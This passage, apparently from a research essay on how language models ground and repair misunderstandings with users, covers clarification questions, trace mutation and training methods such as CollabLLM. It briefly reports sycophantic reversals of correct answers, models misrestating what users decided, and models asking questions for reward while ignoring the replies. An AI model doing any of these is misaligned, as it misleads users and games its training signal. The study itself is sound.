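GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely gave up a right answer, but they also resisted most justified challenges. DeepSeek's model corrected many of its mistakes but also abandoned many right answers. Claude was a "second-guesser" only on the unsolvable problems, where in 1,127 of 2,600 cases it answered 36 after the user suggested it. It was steady on solvable problems, though its correction rate there is uncertain because it had got only about 50 of them wrong.

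"Are you sure?" is the same question whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model can't tell from the wording whether it should change its mind. Whether a general readiness to reconsider helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

accuracy after the challenge = p × k + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of answers that were right beforehand, k is the share of right answers the model keeps, and c is the share of wrong answers it corrects. DeepSeek's model got 95% of the solvable problems right but kept only 56.6% of those answers after being asked "Are you sure?", so its accuracy fell to about 57% even though it corrected most of its mistakes. On the unsolvable problems, the same challenge raised its accuracy from 18% to more than 50%. (An appendix puts the model's accuracy on solvable problems after the challenge at 37%, which is too low to fit the other figures.) To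 do well on both, a model has to check the problem again and change its answer only if it finds a mistake.

These challenges question the model's answer, whereas Ana was explaining her own request. She is the best authority on what she meant, so a model should nearly always accept "I meant the email". She has no such authority over whether the contract needs two witnesses, so there the model should look at the evidence. A model trained to stand firm against users could therefore become worse at repair unless it can tell these cases apart. Vevake Balaraman and colleagues tested corrections like Ana's in 2023. Lachenmaier and colleagues report that the GPT models, which were even older, often failed to take such corrections into account in later replies.

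### Whether the user speaks up

Repair depends on users making corrections, and they may be less willing to correct a machine than a person. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people talk with Cleverbot, a chatbot that often gave strange replies. Some participants read its replies on a screen. Others sat opposite a person who heard the replies through an earpiece and spoke them aloud. In each setting, some participants knew that a machine was producing the words, and the rest thought a person was.

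People were less likely to initiate repair when they knew the words came from a machine, and also when they read the words on a screen. Both conditions usually apply to someone using a chat assistant today. A summary on the London School of Economics website, *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, reports that a person's presence made no difference, but the abstract of the paper it summarizes contradicts this.

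The participants who knew about Cleverbot may have seen no point in explaining themselves to a chatbot that wouldn't understand. Current assistants respond to corrections much better, and in the Claude conversations with friction, about four in five users tried to resolve it. The medium may also be part of the problem. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people writing to each other often initiated repairs but left many of them incomplete.

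A puzzle designed by Poelitz and colleagues shows what happens when neither partner can see that something has gone wrong. The helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker has to build it from a set of 24, many of which look alike. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, half of them as helper and half as worker. For half the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress.

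Pairs built the right pattern significantly more often when the helper could see the work. In earlier experiments with two people, partners who lacked a shared view compensated by describing more, confirming more and asking more questions. When people directed GPT-4.1 without a shared view, however, they made fewer repairs, the model asked for fewer clarifications, and short acceptances dominated the conversation. A developer who counted only repairs would have concluded that these pairs understood each other better, although they made more mistakes.

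The model's replies did little to encourage people to check. In one conversation without a shared view, GPT-4.1 told a person where to put a piece, and the person asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. It could have asked the person to describe the board.

In another conversation, a person had GPT-4.1 rotate a cream piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting a repair. But the target pattern had changed between the puzzles, so the model had no firm reason to assume that the piece needed the same rotation. The experiment also used a model to label the clarifications and repairs, and it tested only GPT-4.1, so it is weak evidence about current models. Still, it suggests that users may stop correcting a partner because they can't see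 the mistakes and their questions don't get useful answers.

### Wrong restatements of what a user decided

A model can misrepresent an earlier decision as well as the latest request. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) uses "trace mutation" to describe when a model distorts something from earlier in a conversation and presents the result as settled. In an invented example, a user writes "I absolutely do not want to get back into specs", and the model replies that the user wants to go back to the specs and that this is a great idea.

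Both real examples come from Bensen's own work with models. In a frustrating coding session, Bensen wrote that they would one day return to a software framework and unify the code with it, but that today they had to escape a loop of problems. The model agreed and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen takes this to mean that the model's plan ruled out a commitment that had only been postponed. In the other example, Bensen asked whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into a section of a document the two had written together. The model answered, "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section", leaving out its own part.

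Bensen argues that such errors are hard to repair because the model sounds as if it agrees with the user and presents its version as what was already said. A user who doesn't object then appears to have confirmed it. If someone later starts a new chat from a summary, the summary may include the wrong version without the original words.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since one person chose the examples from personal sessions and judged them alone. Bensen also showed the coding exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. The error may be hard to spot, or there may have been no reversal, because the model may only have meant that today's plan shouldn't rely on promises about later. Independent readers would need to judge the exchange to settle this. The paper also doesn't show how often such errors occur.

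The invented example would also be fairly easy to repair, because the wrong restatement comes in the next reply, where the user can see it and reject it. The risk is greater when a model restates a decision fifty messages later, or in notes that the user never reads. The agents that recorded ignored proposals as confirmed facts are better evidence of this risk than Bensen's cases.

### What repair requires

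Ana's correction about the email worked because of four features of the exchange, and without any one of them it could have failed.

Ana could see how the assistant had understood her because its reply named the document it had changed, which was the detail it had got wrong. If it had replied "Done", she would have had the same chance to correct it but no reason to. A reply that paraphrased her whole request might have been less useful, because she could easily have skimmed past the word "contract". Evidence of how the model understood a request should concern the choice it had to make on the user's behalf. Sometimes the work itself provides that evidence, as the pictures did for the helpers in the puzzle. Ana still has to read the reply, and the model can make this easier by keeping it short.

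The user could object before the assistant's mistake did any damage. The assistant had already edited the contract when it replied, but it could restore the clause. If it had also sent the contract to the client, her correction would have come too late. In Schegloff's recordings, the second position is usually just talk, which people can take back, but an agent's second position may be an action, as when Yue's agent began trashing emails. When an action is hard to undo, the agent therefore needs to state its interpretation first and give the user time to respond. It can make a small edit first and report it afterward.

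A correction should replace the mistaken detail and keep the rest of the request. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) gives a simple example from a banking app. A user asks to transfer 50 euros to Robert, then says "No 40". The app should change the amount and keep Robert as the recipient, whether the user misspoke or the system misheard. If the user instead says "Also transfer 50 to Mary", the app should create a second transfer and leave the first unchanged.

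Replacing an assumption gets harder as a task goes on, because early guesses tend to persist in a model's later work. Suppose the assistant had used the shortened contract to write a summary for Ben and a payment schedule. It would have to find and correct both, and tell Ana if it had already sent either. Ana can help by saying what was wrong as well as what she wants. If she says "I meant the email, not the contract," the assistant can tell that it should put the clause back in the contract, which it wouldn't do if she only said "cut it from the email too."

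Ana and the model could both check what she had said, because her request was still on her screen and in the model's input. A month later, the model might have only a note that Ana had removed the instalment clause. It could then repeat the mistake, and she would have no way of knowing where it came from. Users need to be able to see and correct the notes a model works from, and each note should link to the messages behind it, including any later correction. Bensen points out that people rarely reread transcripts, so access alone won't be enough. When an assistant relies on an old decision, it could also quote the user's original words next to its interpretation, so that the user can compare the two without searching.

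## When a model should ask and how it can be trained to

If the assistant had asked Ana whether she meant the email or the contract, she wouldn't have had to correct it. But she would have had to answer a question, and if it asked about every such choice, she might as well do the work herself. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the model is to guess wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble the question causes.

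### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

Suppose a question would settle the matter completely. The model should then ask if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of the question. Here are two invented cases, with costs measured in Ana's time. In one, she wants a draft email but hasn't said how formal it should be. In the other, she tells an agent to clear out old files, and it has found a folder that is probably one of them.

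| | Drafting the email | Deleting the folder |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a wrong guess (p)** | 30% | 2% |
| **Cost of a wrong guess (L)** | 40 seconds to get another draft | 8 hours to redo the work |
| **Expected cost of guessing (p × L)** | 12 seconds | 576 seconds |
| **Cost of asking (c)** | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| **Better choice** | Write the draft | Ask |

The agent is much surer about the folder than the assistant is about the email, yet only the agent should ask. Rearranged, the rule is to ask when p is greater than c / L, which is 50% for the email and about 0.07% for the folder. If Ana could restore the folder in two minutes, the expected time lost by guessing would fall to 2.4 seconds, and the agent could go ahead without asking. The assistant can also write the draft and add "I've kept this formal", which takes her a moment to read and makes a wrong guess easier to catch.

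The threshold c / L is a numerical version of the grounding criterion, Clark's standard for when understanding is good enough to move on. For callers to directory enquiries, L was high and c was low. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (Jokinen and Traum, 2026) likewise describes a trade-off between maximising mutual understanding and minimising the effort of reaching it. But Clark's criterion is mutual, whereas the agent makes this calculation alone. If Ana knows that the folder holds the only copy of a signed contract and the agent doesn't, the agent will greatly underestimate L.

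Dialogue systems weighed whether to ask for clarification long before language models. In 2000 Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek described DeepListener, a spoken dialogue system that used expected utility to make this decision. Systems of this kind represented their uncertainty about the user's goal as explicit probabilities. Shaikh and colleagues, who include Horvitz, also mention a later telephone system that predicted when a call would go wrong and transferred the caller to a person early.

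A language model can reply without producing any such estimate, so developers have to ask for one. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the prompt tells an agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves unspecified, and to ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. The rating estimates p but not L, so with a single threshold the agent would treat the email and the folder alike.

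### Questions that settle only part of the matter

Most questions leave some doubt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general rule from decision theory:

value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of acting now

The agent asks the most valuable question, as long as its value outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however unsure the agent is of the answer. If Ana's email would read the same whether the client signs in the morning or the afternoon, the assistant doesn't need to ask which.

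To apply the rule, the agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then drafts a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. For each answer, it revises the probabilities and works out how well its best action would then do. Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

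They describe the method as free of parameters, but someone still has to decide how much to value each result and how heavily to penalize asking a question. The probabilities also come from the model, so an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. Programming allows a check that doesn't rely on stated confidence. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method that *CONTRA* (2026) uses for comparison, has a model write several programs from one request and runs them on the same inputs. If their outputs differ, the request probably leaves something important unspecified.

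### Judging a question by the answer it makes possible

Ordinary preference training doesn't reward a model for asking a question that would improve its later answer, because raters compare only the next reply and never see that later answer.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, extend the comparison by one exchange. Suppose someone asks who won the football final:

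1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, each expecting a particular answer, respond to every question.
3. The model gives each of them a final answer.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A tie goes to the direct answer.
5. Preference training then teaches the model to favour the candidates with higher scores.

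If three in four users mean American football and the rest mean soccer, a direct answer satisfies 75% of them at best, while asking which game they mean could satisfy everyone. If all users mean the same game, either response can satisfy everyone, and the model learns to answer directly.

Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the final answers matched the answers people expected, on a scale of 0 to 100. A version of Llama 3 8B that always answered directly scored 24.8, and one that had learned from examples to ask questions scored 31.5. Further training with a standard reward model, which rates only the next reply, lowered the score slightly to 30.9, while training with the new method raised it to 36.5.

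Some of this gain may not carry over to real users. The simulated user sees the expected answer before responding, whereas someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out responses that contained the answer itself, but hints could remain, and a model might learn to ask for them. Scores also rose from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions with only one interpretation. The researchers take this as a sign that clarification helps more generally, but hints would also raise these scores.

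Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random.

### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look several messages ahead. For each candidate reply, a language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

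task success + interactivity − length penalty

The reward combines task success, measured by comparing the final product with a reference answer, an interactivity rating from another model, and a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. Training then makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

In one example, a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The user objected, but the final program was still wrong. CollabLLM first asked about the choices the request left open, and its program passed every test. The multi-turn reward favoured CollabLLM's questions, although a judge who rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the untrained model's because it looked more complete.

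Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the original model and with a version whose prompt encouraged it to ask questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user. These are the results for the version of CollabLLM that did best overall:

| | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents: similarity to the target text (0–100)** | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| **Programs that passed the tests** | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
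| **Correct answers to hard maths problems** | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| **Interactivity on documents (0–100)** | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is the average relative gain over the prompted model. The absolute gains were two to four points. Interactivity rose much more, but the training had rewarded it directly, and a model rated it in both training and evaluation.

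The study with people is better evidence. In it, 201 participants each used one of the three assistants to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users also finished 10.4% sooner than those with the original model and 15.6% sooner than those with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. So a model that asks questions can save users time, at least in writing tasks where they start with only a rough idea of what they want.

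### Forecasting trouble from the first message

Shaikh and colleagues leave the assistant as it is and add a separate forecaster, the one they used to build RIFTS. To train it, they inserted a label after each user message in WildChat conversations to show what the user did next. For example, if the next message was a correction, the label was "addressing". They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the labels along with the text.

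Afterwards, a developer can give the forecaster a user's first message and get the probability of each label. The software then instructs the assistant to ask the kind of question RIFTS would require, if any.

The forecasts were only modestly better than chance, but GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, was barely better than chance. Because the forecaster learned from people's trouble with OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, it may prompt a newer assistant to ask about things that assistant could handle without asking. It also doesn't estimate how bad a misunderstanding would be. A developer could combine it with the calculation above, using the forecast as a rough guide to p and setting L according to what the assistant is about to do.

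### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

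The most common reasons were these:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
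| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of Claude's stops therefore had little to do with misunderstanding, since an agent without a password can't continue however well it understands the user. In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied something Claude lacked or corrected something it had got wrong, and Claude could perhaps have asked about some of these things. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Claude also did the labelling, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its agent checks with people.

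In a separate sample of agents' actions, from software that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that is right, L is usually small enough for an agent to act on a reasonable guess, and questions matter most before the few actions that cannot be undone. The agent's own judgement matters more as users get used to working with it. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%.

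### Coding agents with missing details

Usage data can't show which questions an agent should have asked. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put several gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers a question only if it is about one of the gaps.

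To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues combine precision (the share of questions that are relevant) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent asks about):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. These are the results on the database tasks, where an agent passes if any of three attempts succeeds:

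| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The fall in the pass rates makes the agents' judgement look worse than it was. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, and one with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only about 14% of attempts. Recall is a fairer measure, but even the best agent guessed at more than a third of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no agent asked about more than half.

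Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't explore the database, its recall fell to 11%, because many gaps became apparent only during the work. But an agent that asks late may already have built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by withholding one piece of information and supplying it at a fixed point in the task. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one set of tasks:

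| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 80% | 57% |
| **10% of the way through** | 78% | 46% |
| **30%** | 50% | 36% |
| **50%** | 44% | 36% |
| **70%** | 39% | 32% |
| **90%** | 39% | 25% |
| **Never** | 40% | 33% |

An agent should therefore find out almost immediately what it is meant to produce, but it can wait a little longer to find out which data to use. Some of these averages come from only a few tasks, so the exact percentages are not reliable. On another set of tasks, where agents were free to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the work, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is odd because every task was missing something.

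These agents are not the strongest of late 2026, and the skill seems trainable. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for a high Ask-F1 score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

### Needless questions

A model that learns to ask more may also ask more when nothing is unclear. On a test of ambiguous and clear questions about short texts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones. GPT-4o did so on 15% and 4%. If one question in ten were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about 30 times in 100 conversations, and about 25 of those questions would be needless. Whether that many needless questions is acceptable depends on L. They would irritate someone checking a date, but a user might gladly put up with them from an agent that can delete files.

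Better questions also reduce the burden on users. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from bug reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages seemed to matter most. They then trained a small model to ask only for details that were likely to help and that the person reporting the bug could supply. That person can give the URL in an error message, for example, but probably not the state of the program's cache. The trained model's questions helped the agent as much as GPT-5's did, but it asked an average of 3.0 per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

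### Training on simulated people

GPT-5 also played the user in that study, with access to the complete report, and most of the training methods described here rely on similar simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested what difference the simulated user makes by training copies of one small assistant in the same way but with different simulated users. One was a language model told to act as a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was a model trained on real people's messages in WildChat.

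In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the imitation of real users won 58%. Role-playing models tend to cooperate and write clearly, so training with them gives an assistant little exposure to people who leave things out or change direction.

This doesn't overturn CollabLLM's results with real people, since Suh and colleagues used a different model and reward. But it means that good scores with a role-played user are weak evidence. The assistant trained that way had improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with its own simulated user. Even the better simulator produced only a modest gain, and people judged the writing help as a whole rather than whether the assistant asked at the right time.

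### Asking without using the answer

A model could also learn to ask questions for the reward and then ignore the replies. RIFTS can't detect this because it checks only whether a response contains the right kind of question. Training for shorter references had a similar weakness, because it taught models to shorten a name without checking that the listener had accepted it.

Rewarding the final result helps because a question then raises the reward only if the answer improves what the model does next. Zhang and colleagues found that their model tended to avoid asking when it couldn't use the reply, but in their main experiment one model asked the question and another used the answer. When they merged the two, Llama 3's score fell from 36.5 to 34.6 and Llama 2's from 32.8 to 28.7. CollabLLM's users noticed the problem too, and one complained of having to repeat information.

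A developer can test whether a model uses the answers to its questions by copying a session just after the model has asked one and giving each copy a different answer. If Ana says "formal" in one copy and "casual" in the other, the two emails the model writes should differ in tone and agree on everything else. The developer can then ask for another email twenty messages later to see whether the model still follows her answer. If the answer has to last for months, the agent will also need a record like the grounding ledger.
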